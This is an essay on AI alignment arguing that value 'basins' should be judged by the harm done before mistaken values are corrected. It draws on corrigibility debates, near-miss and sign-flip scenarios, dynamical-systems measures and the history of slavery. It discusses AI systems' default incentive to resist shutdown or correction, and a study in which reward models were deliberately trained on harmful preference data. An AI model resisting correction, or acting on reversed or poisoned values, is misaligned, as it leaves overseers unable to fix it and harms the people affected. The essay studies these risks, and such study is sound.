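# Harm done while mistaken values are being corrected, and what it says about starting from them

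## The idea that slightly wrong values can correct themselves

People sometimes realize for themselves that their moral beliefs are mistaken. Several writers on AI safety have argued that an AI system whose values are close to good ones may likewise find and correct its errors. If so, developers don't need to get the system's values exactly right at the first attempt. They only need to start it within a value basin, a set of starting values from which a process of correction leads to the same good values.

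Different starting values can all lead to the same good values yet do different amounts of harm on the way. Suppose two AI systems advise hospitals on the care of patients. One starts out holding that doctors should keep bad news from the dying. The other starts out giving no weight to pain that a patient cannot report, so infants and people with advanced dementia go without relief. Nurses and relatives object, the systems reconsider, and within a year both hold the same good values. In that year, the first system has left some people ignorant of their condition and the second has left thousands in pain. If we look only at where the systems ended, the two sets of values were equally good places to start. That is hard to believe, though it is less easy to say exactly what this judgment leaves out and how much the omission matters.

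### What a basin is

The phrase "basin of attraction" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which deals with how states change over time. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back and comes to rest at the lowest point, which is called an attractor. The inside of the bowl is its basin. A marble released outside the rim ends up somewhere else. In symbols, if v(t) is the state at time t and v* is the resting point, the basin of v* is the set of starting states v(0) for which v(t) approaches v* as t grows without limit. The definition doesn't limit how long the marble may take or account for any damage it does on the way.

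For values, the state is what a system or society cares about and how much. In the arguments that follow, self-correction plays the part of gravity, meaning change toward better values that comes from the system's or society's own reasoning and criticism rather than from outside force. The analogy is loose. Nobody has written down equations for how values change, and for now people argue about whether a given starting point lies inside the basin rather than measure it.

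### Fragile value and the near miss

The basin idea opposes an older, more pessimistic one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), one of the field's founding essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits, in detail, human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all of human value except the dislike of repetition might settle on a single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Similarly, a mind that doesn't require feelings to correspond to something real would fill the future with the feeling of discovery but no discoveries. Yudkowsky holds that more than one possible omission would be fatal by itself, but not that every omission would be.

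Yudkowsky claims that a small error in values can produce an enormous loss, and that the loss will not correct itself. He argues for the second claim separately. He expects readers to ask whether a very intelligent mind would notice that its values were wrong and rewrite them. He replies that change for the better needs a criterion of what is better, and that this criterion physically exists only in human brains. Once the values are gone, he writes, "there will be nothing left to want to bring" them back.

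Defenders of the basin idea dispute the claim that slightly wrong values will stay wrong. They can accept that small errors in values can cause large losses, and some do, but this should make them uneasy. If a slight error can do vast damage when it lasts forever, it may do a lot of damage even if it is corrected after a year.

Values that are close to good ones but wrong in some respect are called a near miss. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, points out that a near miss in this sense may cause great injury precisely because the builders of an AI came so close to the target, which is almost the opposite of the usual meaning, an accident that did not happen. An AI designed only to make paperclips would have no reason to create minds like ours, but one designed to fill the universe with happy minds might fill it with depressed and anxious ones if its idea of happiness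 were slightly skewed. His most extreme toy case is an AI that represents human values perfectly except for one flipped sign, and so pursues their exact opposite.

A small error by a person can also do more harm than a large one. In 2016 Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, told a colleague that a fraudulent email was "legitimate". He said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik observes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. He is unsure whether near misses are worse overall than wild ones. A wild miss, such as a system that maximizes paperclips, might simulate minds in agony as a means to its end, and a near miss might keep enough human inhibition to avoid the very worst outcomes. Even so, the distance between two sets of values is a poor guide to how much the results of acting on them will differ.

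### An agent that accepts correction

The best-known argument for a basin starts from corrigibility. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term in this field. An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the default incentives for rational agents to resist. Those incentives exist because being shut down or having its preferences changed would interfere with almost any goal a system might have. The paper it announced analysed designs with a shutdown button and reported that no proposal yet met all its requirements.

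Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, then gave the word a much broader sense in *Corrigibility* (2017). For him, a corrigible agent helps its overseer, the person or group it works for, to find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in control. He argued that there is a basin around such agents, a neighbourhood of imperfect starting points that lead to the same place. Agents generally prefer to build other agents that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of what its overseer wants should be expected to pass the distortion on, perhaps with new errors. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even where its own picture of them is faulty. Even if it has only a rough idea of what the overseer wants, it can work out that the overseer would like that idea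 to be improved. So it helps to improve the idea, and the improved agent has the same reason to continue.

Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because a stumble does no lasting damage. This is true only for a certain kind of deference. If an agent has long-term values of its own and accepts correction merely because correction happens to serve them, he writes, a slight divergence from the overseer's values turns the two into adversaries, and the agent has a reason to stop cooperating. The agent's attitude to correction must be roughly right at the start, but the rest can be corrected later.

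He calls the post rambling and the argument not at all formal, and he grants that some small changes to a mind would stop it from correcting itself. An agent that has to learn corrigibility can also learn it badly. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) develops this objection. Gillen expects engineers to fix every flaw they can detect and then run out of evidence. They are like a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake, who will fix the leaks and the drag but learn little about how the ship would handle a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Whether this objection defeats the idea that values can return to good ones is a large, separate question. The objection also matters for timing, because a system is likely to act longest on the flaws that no test reveals.

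Christiano says in his post that because corrigibility is a basin, we can treat failures as discrete events and stop worrying about slight perturbations. This is reasonable for his purpose, which was to show that errors need not accumulate from one generation of systems to the next. But it leaves out slight errors that are later corrected, along with whatever the system did before the correction.

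### When the overseer is wrong

Christiano's agent converges on its overseer's values. Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) what follows if those values are distorted. He notes that people give too much weight to the religion or ideology of their day and too little to other serious moral concerns. They avoid arguments against what they already believe, give status to those who are morally certain, and choose advisers who agree with them. They may also blunder when a new technology gives them unfamiliar choices, such as which changes to make to their own minds.

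Wei Dai then treats the overseer and the AI as one agent. If people can be wrong about their own values, as he openly assumes, this combined agent starts from a distorted version of the true ones, and even a perfectly corrigible AI does nothing by itself to remove the distortion. In the hospital case, if the doctors gave no weight to pain that patients cannot report, a corrigible system would apply their view on every ward. So anyone who concludes that a corrigible AI is safe must also assume a second basin, around human values themselves, in which the people and the AI can move toward those values together. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, the announcement of a paper on AI and suffering, similarly warns that technical alignment with society's present, flawed values could preserve and amplify its blind spots.

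This is a problem for Christiano, who had offered tolerance of error as an advantage of corrigible agents over "ambitious value learning", in which an AI tries to learn human values outright and then acts on them. That advantage shrinks if human values have a broad basin around them, because an AI that learned them imperfectly might also recover. If they have no such basin, corrigibility is less safe than it looked.

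Replying to Wei Dai's post, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, guessed that a broad basin exists if people are "appropriately careful", and that it is very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. He thought people were less likely to be mistaken about broad principles of learning and thinking than about particular values, and that sufficiently good principles would correct the particular values. Another commenter flatly rejected the extension, arguing that a person's deep preferences are already a fact about that person and that every AI in a chain of successors refers to the same overseers, so a capable enough AI will work out what they really want despite their surface opinions. That may be right, but until the AI has worked this out, it has to act on those surface opinions.

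In *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024), Roger Dearnaley argues more broadly that almost any agent with nearly right values will converge on the right ones if it wants to be improved, whether or not anyone designed it to be corrigible or to learn values. He begins from the fact that people build AI systems for a purpose. An AI that understands this can see that fallible engineers produced its values and may have got them wrong. It cannot use those values to check themselves, because an agent judging by any set of values will conclude that it should keep them. It can also see that its makers would want any such error corrected, which makes the error a design fault, like a hole in a boat. If the agent is also unselfish, putting what people want ahead of what it wants, it will work to correct the fault or help its makers do so.

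Dearnaley thinks builders would miss this basin only through a blunder as basic as designing an aircraft without wings. His evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4 whether humans would want a misaligned AI to correct its goals, received a sensible answer, and concluded that the model was probably already inside the basin. A commenter raised the standard objection that a system can know what humans want without having that as its goal. Dearnaley added conditions in a longer sequel, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024): the agent must stay willing to revise its values even after many revisions, the process must aim at what humans want, and it must make net progress without leaving the basin.

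Even if Dearnaley is right about the convergence, his definition of "corrected" allows for catastrophic harm along the way. In parentheses near the end of the earlier post, he says the word covers a scenario in which AIs wipe out the human race, work out only later that this was a mistake, and then recreate us. It also covers one in which the AI is aligned to a small group and everyone else dies. He takes this seriously, and suggests that builders might want to get rather more right than the bare minimum, but by his definition both scenarios still count as successful convergence.

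### Judging a basin by where it ends

Few people would call that outcome a success in the ordinary sense, but milder versions of the same judgement are common. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, gave one of the clearest statements in a comment under Wei Dai's post. His impression was that the largest share of people in that community regard the defects on Wei Dai's list as "unfortunate but acceptable" in a safe transition to a world with superintelligent machines, because something recognisably human survives. Dalrymple himself agreed with Wei Dai that these outcomes are bad, but held that they are existentially bad only if they plausibly become locked in, meaning that nobody can correct the mistaken values any longer. More exactly, they must persist through a substantial fraction of the future that our actions can affect, with later times discounted exponentially.

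Such remarks come close to the endpoint view, the position that we should judge a value basin only, or almost only, by the values it finally leads to. It would be unfair to attribute all of this view to Dalrymple, because "existentially bad" covers only the very worst outcomes, and others can still be terrible. His criterion also uses an exponential discount, which gives early years more weight than late ones, so a mistake that took centuries to correct might still count as existentially bad, depending on how steep the discount is.

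AI developers have reason to consider both where a model's values end up and what happens on the way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its AI model Claude, says that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Taken alone, that is close to the endpoint view. A few pages later, Anthropic explains that people must be able to correct the model because training may leave it with harmful values, which humans should catch "before they proliferate or have a negative impact on the world". That concern is about what happens before the correction, and it would make sense even if the correction were certain.

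The endpoint view is right that a start that leads back to good values is, to that extent, much better than one that does not, since harm from mistaken values may never stop outside the basin. But starting points inside the basin all lead to the same values, by definition, so anything that makes one better than another must lie in the path. Christiano and Dearnaley both count a basin's breadth in its favour, and breadth does help with ending up at good values. However, the further out the edge lies, the worse the starting points the basin may include, even some from which the return passes through catastrophe.

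The thesis to be tested is that a basin should be judged both by whether mistaken values in it return to good ones and by how much harm is done before they do, since these are separate properties. The correction interval is the time from the first action on a mistaken value until the resulting harm stops, and accumulated harm is the total harm done in that interval. The thesis combines arguments from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else, and is not a named theory. Wei Dai contributes the case of the distorted overseer, Tomasik the case of a near miss that does more damage than a wide one, and Dearnaley, in a parenthesis, the case of an extinction that counts as corrected.

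## How to measure the harm done before correction

In the hospital case, the harm done on any one day depends on the system's pace (how many consequential decisions it makes), its reach (how many patients each decision affects), the severity of a mistaken decision for each patient, and the remaining error, which is the share of decisions that still go wrong because of the mistaken value. Multiplying these together gives the day's harm. Adding up the days, from the first mistaken decision until the harm stops, gives the accumulated harm:

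H = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) · r(t) · p(t) · e(t) dt

Here s is severity, r is reach, p is pace, e is remaining error and T is the length of the correction interval. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, each about one patient, and a tenth of them leave the patient in pain for a day. The system then does 100 patient-days of harm every day.

The error in values, e, is the hard quantity to measure. One could at least count the share of actions that go wrong, provided one knows what an agent with good values would have done instead. People tend to think of the error as a distance between two sets of values, which nobody knows how to measure.

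The philosopher Toby Ord has already added up value over time in this way, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and takes the area under it as the total value of the future. The value of changing course is the area between the old curve and the new one. Accumulated harm is likewise the area between the curve a society follows while it is mistaken and the curve it would have followed with good values. Neither Ord nor the formula discounts later times, so pain in the tenth month counts as much as the same pain in the first. Dalrymple's criterion discounts exponentially, so it would give a different total.

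The closest precedent comes from the mathematics of basins. In *Timing of Transients*, Kittel, Heitzig and colleagues (2016) looked for a way to measure how long a disturbed system takes to return to its attractor. Most smooth systems get ever closer to the attractor without reaching it, so any threshold for having returned is arbitrary, and a slightly different threshold can give a very different time. One of their solutions was to add up the system's distance from the attractor over all time, which they called the Area under Distance Curve. The last stretch adds almost nothing to this area, so the choice of threshold no longer matters. They note that the distance can represent costs or damages. They had carbon cycles and power grids in mind, but if the damage is harm from mistaken values, the area measures the accumulated harm.

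They also give an example in which two starting points have exactly the same area, but one arrives a little before a reference path and the other a little after it. Knowing when a correction finished is therefore not enough to know how much harm came before it.

### The stages of the correction interval

The correction interval runs from the first harm to the end of the practice. In between, someone recognizes the mistake, then wide agreement forms, and then a decision follows, such as a change in the law. People often date a moral correction to one of these stages, but harm continues through all of them.

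Suppose, again as an illustration, that in the hospital system that leaves 100 patients a day in pain, a nurse works out on day 60 what is going wrong. By day 150 most of the doctors agree with her. On day 240 the board orders a change, and on day 365 the last ward carries it out. The total is 36,500 patient-days of pain, of which only 6,000 came before anybody had noticed the problem. Another 9,000 came while the nurse was persuading the doctors, and 9,000 more while the board was deciding. The remaining 12,500, about a third of the total, came after the board's decision, when everyone in authority already held the right view.

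For this reason, e has to measure error in what a system or society does, not in what it believes. The distinction matters because practice often doesn't follow belief closely, as the long campaign against slavery shows.

Stopping a mistaken system from spreading doesn't stop the harm it does where it is already in use. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes a related distinction while modeling how fast companies should develop AI. Gan separates the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far developers advance and not on how quickly. A pause in development removes the danger of advancing for as long as it lasts, but the danger from models already in use continues. Likewise, if the hospital board had only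 refused on day 150 to install the system on more wards, the 100 patients a day would have gone on suffering.

### When action grows faster than correction

In the hospital, the error stayed constant until the practice changed. Suppose instead that it shrinks by the same proportion every year. If k is this correction rate and e₀ is the initial error, the remaining error after t years is e₀·exp(−kt). Activity, meaning pace times reach, tends to grow as a society gains people and machines or as an AI system gains users. If it starts at a₀ and grows at a rate g, it is a₀·exp(gt). With severity fixed at 1, the harm done per year is

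a₀e₀ · exp((g − k)t).

If k exceeds g, meaning that the error halves in less time than activity takes to double, the yearly harm shrinks and its total over all time is a₀e₀/(k − g). If k equals g, the yearly harm stays constant, and if k is smaller than g, it grows. In the last two cases the total rises without limit unless activity levels off, even though the values still converge on good ones.

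The table shows this calculation in arbitrary units of harm, with an initial error of 1. An error that halves every 50 years has a correction rate of about 0.0139 per year. All the figures are illustrative and do not describe any real society.

| Case | Starting activity | Growth of activity per year | Error halves every | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 0 | 50 years | about 72 |
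| Slow growth | 1 | 1% | 50 years | about 259 |
| Slow growth, only correction ten times faster | 1 | 1% | 5 years | about 8 |
| Everything ten times faster | 10 | 10% | 5 years | about 259 |
| Only action and its growth ten times faster | 10 | 10% | 50 years | about 8,500 in the first 50 years, and rising |

Growth of only 1% a year more than triples the total harm and shifts it later. Without growth, half of the harm occurs in the first 50 years. With growth, reaching the halfway point takes 179 years, and by then only about 8% of the original error is left. People living then would have good reason to think that their society had almost finished correcting itself, even though half the harm was still to come.

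Now suppose that everything happens ten times faster. The system initially does ten times as much harm per year, but each phase lasts a tenth as long, so the total is still 259. If only action speeds up, the total reaches about 8,500 within 50 years, compared with about 45 in the slow-growth case. By then half of the error has gone, as in the slow-growth case, but even if activity stopped growing for good, the remaining error would do about 53,500 more units of harm as it faded. In this model, speeding up adds harm only when correction doesn't keep pace with action.

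Economists have found a similar result for the total risk that civilization destroys itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, plot the chance of catastrophe in each period as a curve and call the area under it cumulative risk. If this chance depends only on the state of technology, moving faster through the same states cannot raise the area, and lowers it if it was finite, because civilization spends less time in each dangerous state.

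That result holds only if everything speeds up together. In the counterexample, the danger at time t is a technology factor, (1 + t)ⁿ, multiplied by a safety factor that improves on a fixed schedule, (1 + t)⁻². As an illustration, if n is ½, cumulative risk is 2, and civilization has roughly a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If faster technology raises n to 1½ while the safety schedule stays the same, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the danger in any given year still falls towards zero.

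Speeding everything up reduces the total in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model but leaves it unchanged in the table above, because the toy model counts harm per action and a faster system takes the same actions sooner. Some harm depends instead on how long a situation lasts. A prisoner held under an unjust law loses a year of liberty for each year the law is in force, however fast the courts work. If growth and correction both run ten times faster but starting activity remains at 1, the toy model's total falls from 259 to 26.

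A more serious objection is that growth and correction may not be independent. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, a richer society is willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth itself helps reduce the danger. A later version of their paper (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Perhaps wealth also gives people the leisure and information to notice whom they are hurting. If so, raising g would also raise k, and the toy model is too pessimistic. But the planner in their model knows about the danger and wants to avoid it, whereas people who act on a mistaken value don't yet think there is anything to correct. Greater wealth may let them do more of what they are already doing.

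### The width of a basin and its cost

When activity doesn't grow, total harm is a₀e₀/k, so it rises in direct proportion to the initial error. The time needed for correction rises only with the logarithm of the initial error, because the error falls from e₀ to some small level ε after ln(e₀/ε)/k years. For example, if an error counts as corrected once it has shrunk to 0.01, and its half-life is 50 years, an initial error of 0.1 takes about 166 years to correct and does about 7 units of harm in total. An initial error of 1 takes twice as long, about 332 years, but does ten times the harm, about 72 units.

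The contrast is even sharper in the simplest example that Kittel and colleagues solve exactly. Damage there rises with the square of the distance from the attractor, assuming that being twice as far away is four times as bad. The delay in returning rises only with the logarithm of that distance, so the least damage compatible with a given delay quadruples with every additional 0.69 units of delay.

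A wide basin may therefore contain some starting points that lead to a great deal of harm before correction, and comparing by arrival time can make them look only moderately worse than the others. Widening a basin doesn't make any starting point inside it worse, but it would be a mistake to infer from the width that it hardly matters where in the basin one starts.

Physicists have run into the same difficulty in measuring how robust a system is. One common measure, basin stability, is the probability that a system returns to its attractor after a large random disturbance. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, object that this ignores damage done before the system returns. They illustrate this with a drawing of a penguin skiing down a mountain. From one starting point, it goes over a cliff and slides the rest of the way on its back.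 Basin stability counts this as a success because the penguin still reaches the goal.

Hellmann and colleagues give a more sobering example, a simple model of the Earth's carbon cycle. On some paths in the model, the land recovers only after passing through a desert state, with almost no carbon left in plants and soil. They note that civilization would have collapsed in the meantime. Dearnaley's case, in which AIs exterminate humanity and later recreate it, has the same structure. When Hellmann and colleagues increased the amount of carbon that people take from the land each year, the share of starting points from which the land recovers stayed constant over a wide range, but the share from which it recovers *without* passing through the desert state fell.

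One remedy is to count only the acceptable part of the basin. In *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2016) define a measure that includes a starting point only if the system returns from it and the path meets a further condition, such as a limit on the time taken or the total damage. The result can never be larger than ordinary basin stability, and it can change when basin stability doesn't. They adjusted one setting step by step in a well-known model of convection. For much of the range the basin kept its size, but from a growing share of its starting points the system wandered chaotically for a long time before it settled.

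The same idea applies to the toy model. Suppose the basin contains every initial error from 0 to 1, and people would tolerate at most 36 units of accumulated harm. If activity doesn't grow, half of the basin stays within that limit. If activity grows by 1% a year, only initial errors below about 0.14 do, which is about a seventh of the basin, though every starting point still leads to the same values as before. If activity grows faster than the error shrinks and never levels off, any initial error, however small, eventually exceeds the limit.

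The limit of 36 is arbitrary, and any limit is a moral judgement that cannot be derived mathematically. The limit is also crude, because it treats a path that does 35 units of harm as acceptable and one that does 37 as no better than never returning. The measure also depends on how likely each starting point is. If builders can reliably start an AI system close to the centre, harmful starting points near the edge matter less.

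### Small errors with severe effects

Starting close to good values would be enough if harm never exceeded some fixed multiple of the distance from them. The toy model assumes something like this, since it keeps severity at 1 and has harm shrink as the error shrinks. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

Tomasik calls the flipped-sign case SignFlip and suggests a cosmic ray striking the computer as its cause. A better description of the makers' values makes the result worse, because the AI can aim more precisely at the opposite of those values. He presents this as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix a sign flipped by a cosmic ray, and independent teams that each wrote out the values could catch a human mistake.

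Something like it has nevertheless happened on a small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early report from OpenAI on training models with human ratings, describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured text with negative rather than positive sentiment. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also reversed a penalty that normally keeps the model's output close to ordinary language, so the model wrote fluent text with negative sentiment. The report describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It presumably did little harm, since the model was experimental and had very little reach.

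More recent work suggests that a reversal can spread to other subjects. A reward model scores another model's outputs during training, so its preferences shape that model's. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained a reward model further on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, each pair marked to favour the harmful answer. The reward model's preferences then flipped in seven other areas that the training had not covered, and flipped more completely than when the researchers used the same data on the language model it was built from. The researchers chose harmful data on purpose, so the result does not show how often honest mistakes have such effects. It does indicate that the size of a change in training is a poor guide to how many decisions will go wrong afterwards.

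Tomasik calls the case of the skewed idea of happiness MisconfiguredMinds. He expects the suffering there to be far less dense than in SignFlip, because it would be a by-product rather than the goal. In the harm formula, severity is lower, but reach is as large as physically possible.

Whether SignFlip is close to good values depends on how we measure distance. Its source code is nearly right, but it wants the exact opposite of what we want. If we measure distance by how much harm a set of values leads to, then values a small distance from good ones do little harm by definition, but builders can't tell how close they are until they see the harm. The distances they can observe beforehand, such as the number of errors in a specification or the amount of bad training data, don't limit how severe the harm can be.

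People also produce more ordinary near misses. Tomasik cites the Buddhist custom of releasing captive animals out of mercy, which has become a trade in some places. Hunters trap birds, sell them to devout buyers who set them free, and wait nearby to catch them again. Some of the animals are hurt or die. Nobody would trap birds for this purpose if the buyers were indifferent to animals. As he says, human concern for animals presumably still prevents more suffering than it causes.

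This doesn't show that near misses are worse than wide ones on the whole, and Tomasik doesn't claim that it does. He sketches the risk of near misses as a hump, which is close to zero if nobody tries to give AI human values, peaks somewhere in between, and falls to zero if they succeed perfectly. The sketch leaves out every other source of suffering, including the wide misses on the left of the hump. He also thinks a near-miss AI might misunderstand what a conscious mind is, and so create far fewer conscious minds, and perhaps less suffering, than an AI with exactly human values. But the extreme case worries him. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, then a one-in-a-million chance of SignFlip doubles the expected amount. He calls this calculation simplistic. Still, a few bad cases are enough to show that a small distance from human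 values does not limit how severe the harm can be, even if the average case is not bad.

### Limits of the model

Values rarely improve smoothly. Correction may stall for decades, reverse, or happen almost overnight, and this pattern can matter as much as the average speed. In the toy model without growth, a practice that continues unchanged for 72 years and then stops abruptly does the same harm as one that halves every 50 years. With growth of 1% a year, the first does about 106 units of harm and the second about 259, because what remains of the second practice continues in a much larger world.

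The formula also puts all harm on one scale. Ord says this requires that value be at least roughly quantitative, and that one can assign each part of it to a particular time and then add up the parts. Anyone who thinks that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death will reject the sum. Ord adds that his framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. Two paths could have the same accumulated harm even though only one involved enslaving people.

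When a harm can happen only once, the monthly figure is a chance rather than an amount. Gan studies one such harm, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A 1% chance each month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of the catastrophe in that year is about 11%, because it cannot happen twice. The catastrophe would also end the correction, which would show that the starting point was not safely inside the basin.

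Nobody can calculate e without knowing which values are good. People acting on a mistaken value will estimate its error as zero, and a later generation that recalculates it may also be mistaken. Pace and reach are easier to measure. A hospital can count how many patients its system treats each day without knowing which of the system's values are wrong.

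## Slow corrections in history: slavery and animal farming

People can sometimes measure the error in their ancestors' values, though rarely in their own. Almost everyone now agrees that it was wrong to buy and sell human beings, so every slaving voyage across the Atlantic counts as a mistaken action. Merchants, port officials and census takers left enough records for historians to estimate how many people those voyages carried, and when. One can therefore divide the harm, as in the hospital example, into what was done before anyone in the slaveholding societies had objected in writing and what was done after.

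### From the first protest to the last emancipation

In April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a two-page protest against fellow Quakers who kept slaves. It was the first of its kind in Britain's North American colonies, according to the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*. They began with the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, and said it applies whatever a person's descent or colour. They reminded their readers how much people at sea feared being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery. They argued that buying a stolen person is no better than stealing one, and that owners who separated wives from husbands and gave them to other men were forcing them to commit adultery. They also asked whether enslaved people did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep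 them enslaved. They asked for an explanation if Christians really were at liberty to do such things.

The local monthly meeting found the matter "so weighty that we think it not Expedient for us to meddle with it" and passed the protest to the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia. That meeting also found it too weighty and sent it on to the yearly meeting in Burlington, New Jersey, which voted to take no position on slavery.

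Legal abolition took two hundred years. In 1787 campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and the United States banned the import of slaves from January 1808. Parliament passed its act against slavery itself in 1833. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) lists the emancipations that followed: the British Caribbean in 1834, the French Caribbean in 1848, the Dutch colonies in 1863, the United States in 1865, Cuba in 1886 and Brazil in 1888.

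The choice of 1688 as the date of recognition is somewhat arbitrary. Enslaved people already knew that something was wrong. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his work on British abolitionism, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that nearly every spiritual or ethical tradition has described slavery as in some way "against nature". The Germantown protest shows only that by 1688 members of a slaveholding community had written out the argument in full. An earlier date would put still more of the harm after recognition.

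### How many people embarked at each stage

The standard source for these estimates is SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* database, which estimates that 12.5 million people embarked in Africa between 1501 and 1866. The estimates used here cover 25-year periods. The table splits these periods at the dates above by assuming an even flow within each one, so its figures are approximate.

| Stage | Years | People embarked | Share of total |
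|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the Germantown protest | 1501–1688 | about 1.8 million | 14% |
| From the protest to the founding of the abolition society | 1689–1787 | about 5.8 million | 46% |
| From the society to the British and US bans | 1788–1807 | about 1.6 million | 13% |
| After the bans | 1808–1866 | about 3.3 million | 27% |

About 10.7 million people, or 86% of the total, embarked after the Germantown protest. Uneven flow within periods could change that figure only slightly, since 10.4 million embarked after 1700. Half of all the people the ships carried left Africa after about 1770, more than eighty years after the protest.

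The figure for the years after 1807 is less certain. It could in principle be anywhere between 2.0 and 3.9 million, depending on how much of the 1801–1825 traffic came after the bans. A separate count by Domingues da Silva and colleagues supports the middle of that range. They find that slave ships landed 2.8 million people after formal abolition began. SlaveVoyages estimates that over the whole history of the trade, 10.7 million of the 12.5 million people who embarked also disembarked, so about one in seven was lost. If the same share was lost after 1807, about 3.3 million people embarked in those years.

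Most of the harm of the trade therefore came after somebody had stated the objection, but this depends on where one starts counting. Only about 39% of the captives were embarked after the organised campaign began in 1787. A large share after the first dissent is also to be expected, because a lone dissenter precedes most reforms by a long time. Four men in a small town had no power over ships in Luanda or Liverpool, so the first appearance of a good argument should not be taken as a sign that a practice will soon end.

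### A ban on the trade and the growth of slavery

Embarkations measure the slave trade but not how many people were enslaved. The difference matters most in the United States, where slavery grew after the trade was banned. The census of 1790 counted about 700,000 enslaved people, or 18% of the country's population, according to *Genetic landscape of Gullah African Americans*. By 1860 there were nearly four million, two million of them on cotton plantations, according to the historical section of *Walking While Black*, an article on Black Americans' access to nature. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that four million people were enslaved in all of the Americas just before the British and US bans, about as many as the United States alone held half a century later.

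The enslaved population grew by about 2.5% a year between the two censuses, doubling every 28 years. If it grew steadily, people in the United States spent a combined total of roughly 130 million years in slavery over that period. Nearly nine-tenths of those years came after the import ban of 1808, and half came after about 1838, when slavery in the British Caribbean had already ended. This calculation is rough, but it gives a very different impression from the table of embarkations. Measured in years of bondage instead of voyages, most of the harm in the United States came after the first objection and even after Congress had acted.

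Congress had banned slave imports, but the enslaved population grew mainly through births. Of the seven to eight million people who came out of slavery around the Atlantic after 1800, the large majority were born in the Americas. The demographic historian J. David Hacker estimates that about 10 million people were enslaved in the United States alone over the whole history of slavery there, and that they worked some 410 billion hours.

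British reformers made a similar misjudgement. Brown explains that they expected slavery to decline steadily once the slave trade ended. When it did not, they first suspected planters of smuggling and proposed a register of slaves to detect it. Then they tried to make slavery milder. Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate in any meaningful way, and the campaigners only then pushed for gradual and finally immediate emancipation. This took about a quarter of a century, during which the people in charge of the correction mostly agreed on the aim but were wrong about how to achieve it.

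### Why the harm grew

In the harm formula, pace was the number of voyages and purchases per year, and reach was the number of people each one affected. The average voyage embarked 304 people. If that average held in both periods, ships made about 95 voyages a year in the last quarter of the seventeenth century and about 264 a year in the last quarter of the eighteenth. The number of people embarked per year rose from about 29,000 to 80,000, or about 1% a year, which happens to be the rate in the toy model's slow-growth case. Eltis's older estimates, in *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, start lower and so rise more steeply, from 510,000 people in the earlier quarter-century to 1.9 million in the later one.

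Demand for plantation crops drove this growth. In the Caribbean and Brazil, deaths among enslaved workers exceeded births, and planters bought replacements. On the North American mainland, the cotton gin, a machine from the 1790s that separates the fibre from the seeds, made it profitable to grow cotton over a far larger area. Most buyers of these crops lived elsewhere. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The South's Peculiar Institution* points out that British capital and customers shaped the demand for American slave-grown crops both before and after independence. Britain stopped carrying slaves in 1807 and freed those in its own colonies in the 1830s, but its mills kept buying cotton picked by enslaved people.

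Growth also made correction harder. Textile factories, shipping companies, banks and insurers in the northern United States profited from slavery too, so people who owned no plantations also had a stake in it. Slaveholders could spend part of their profits on defending slavery in legislatures and in print. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of another interview with Brown, antislavery movements were rare in history mainly because people had enormous incentives to deny that slavery was repugnant and to crush opposition with violence.

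The history of slavery counts against the hope that a richer society will correct itself faster. For much of that history, wealth seems to have slowed correction, because slavery enriched the people who would have had to end it. But wealth also helped abolition. Britain could press other governments to abandon the slave trade because it was by then the most powerful country in the world, and Brown thinks no other country would have abolished slavery without Britain's example or force.

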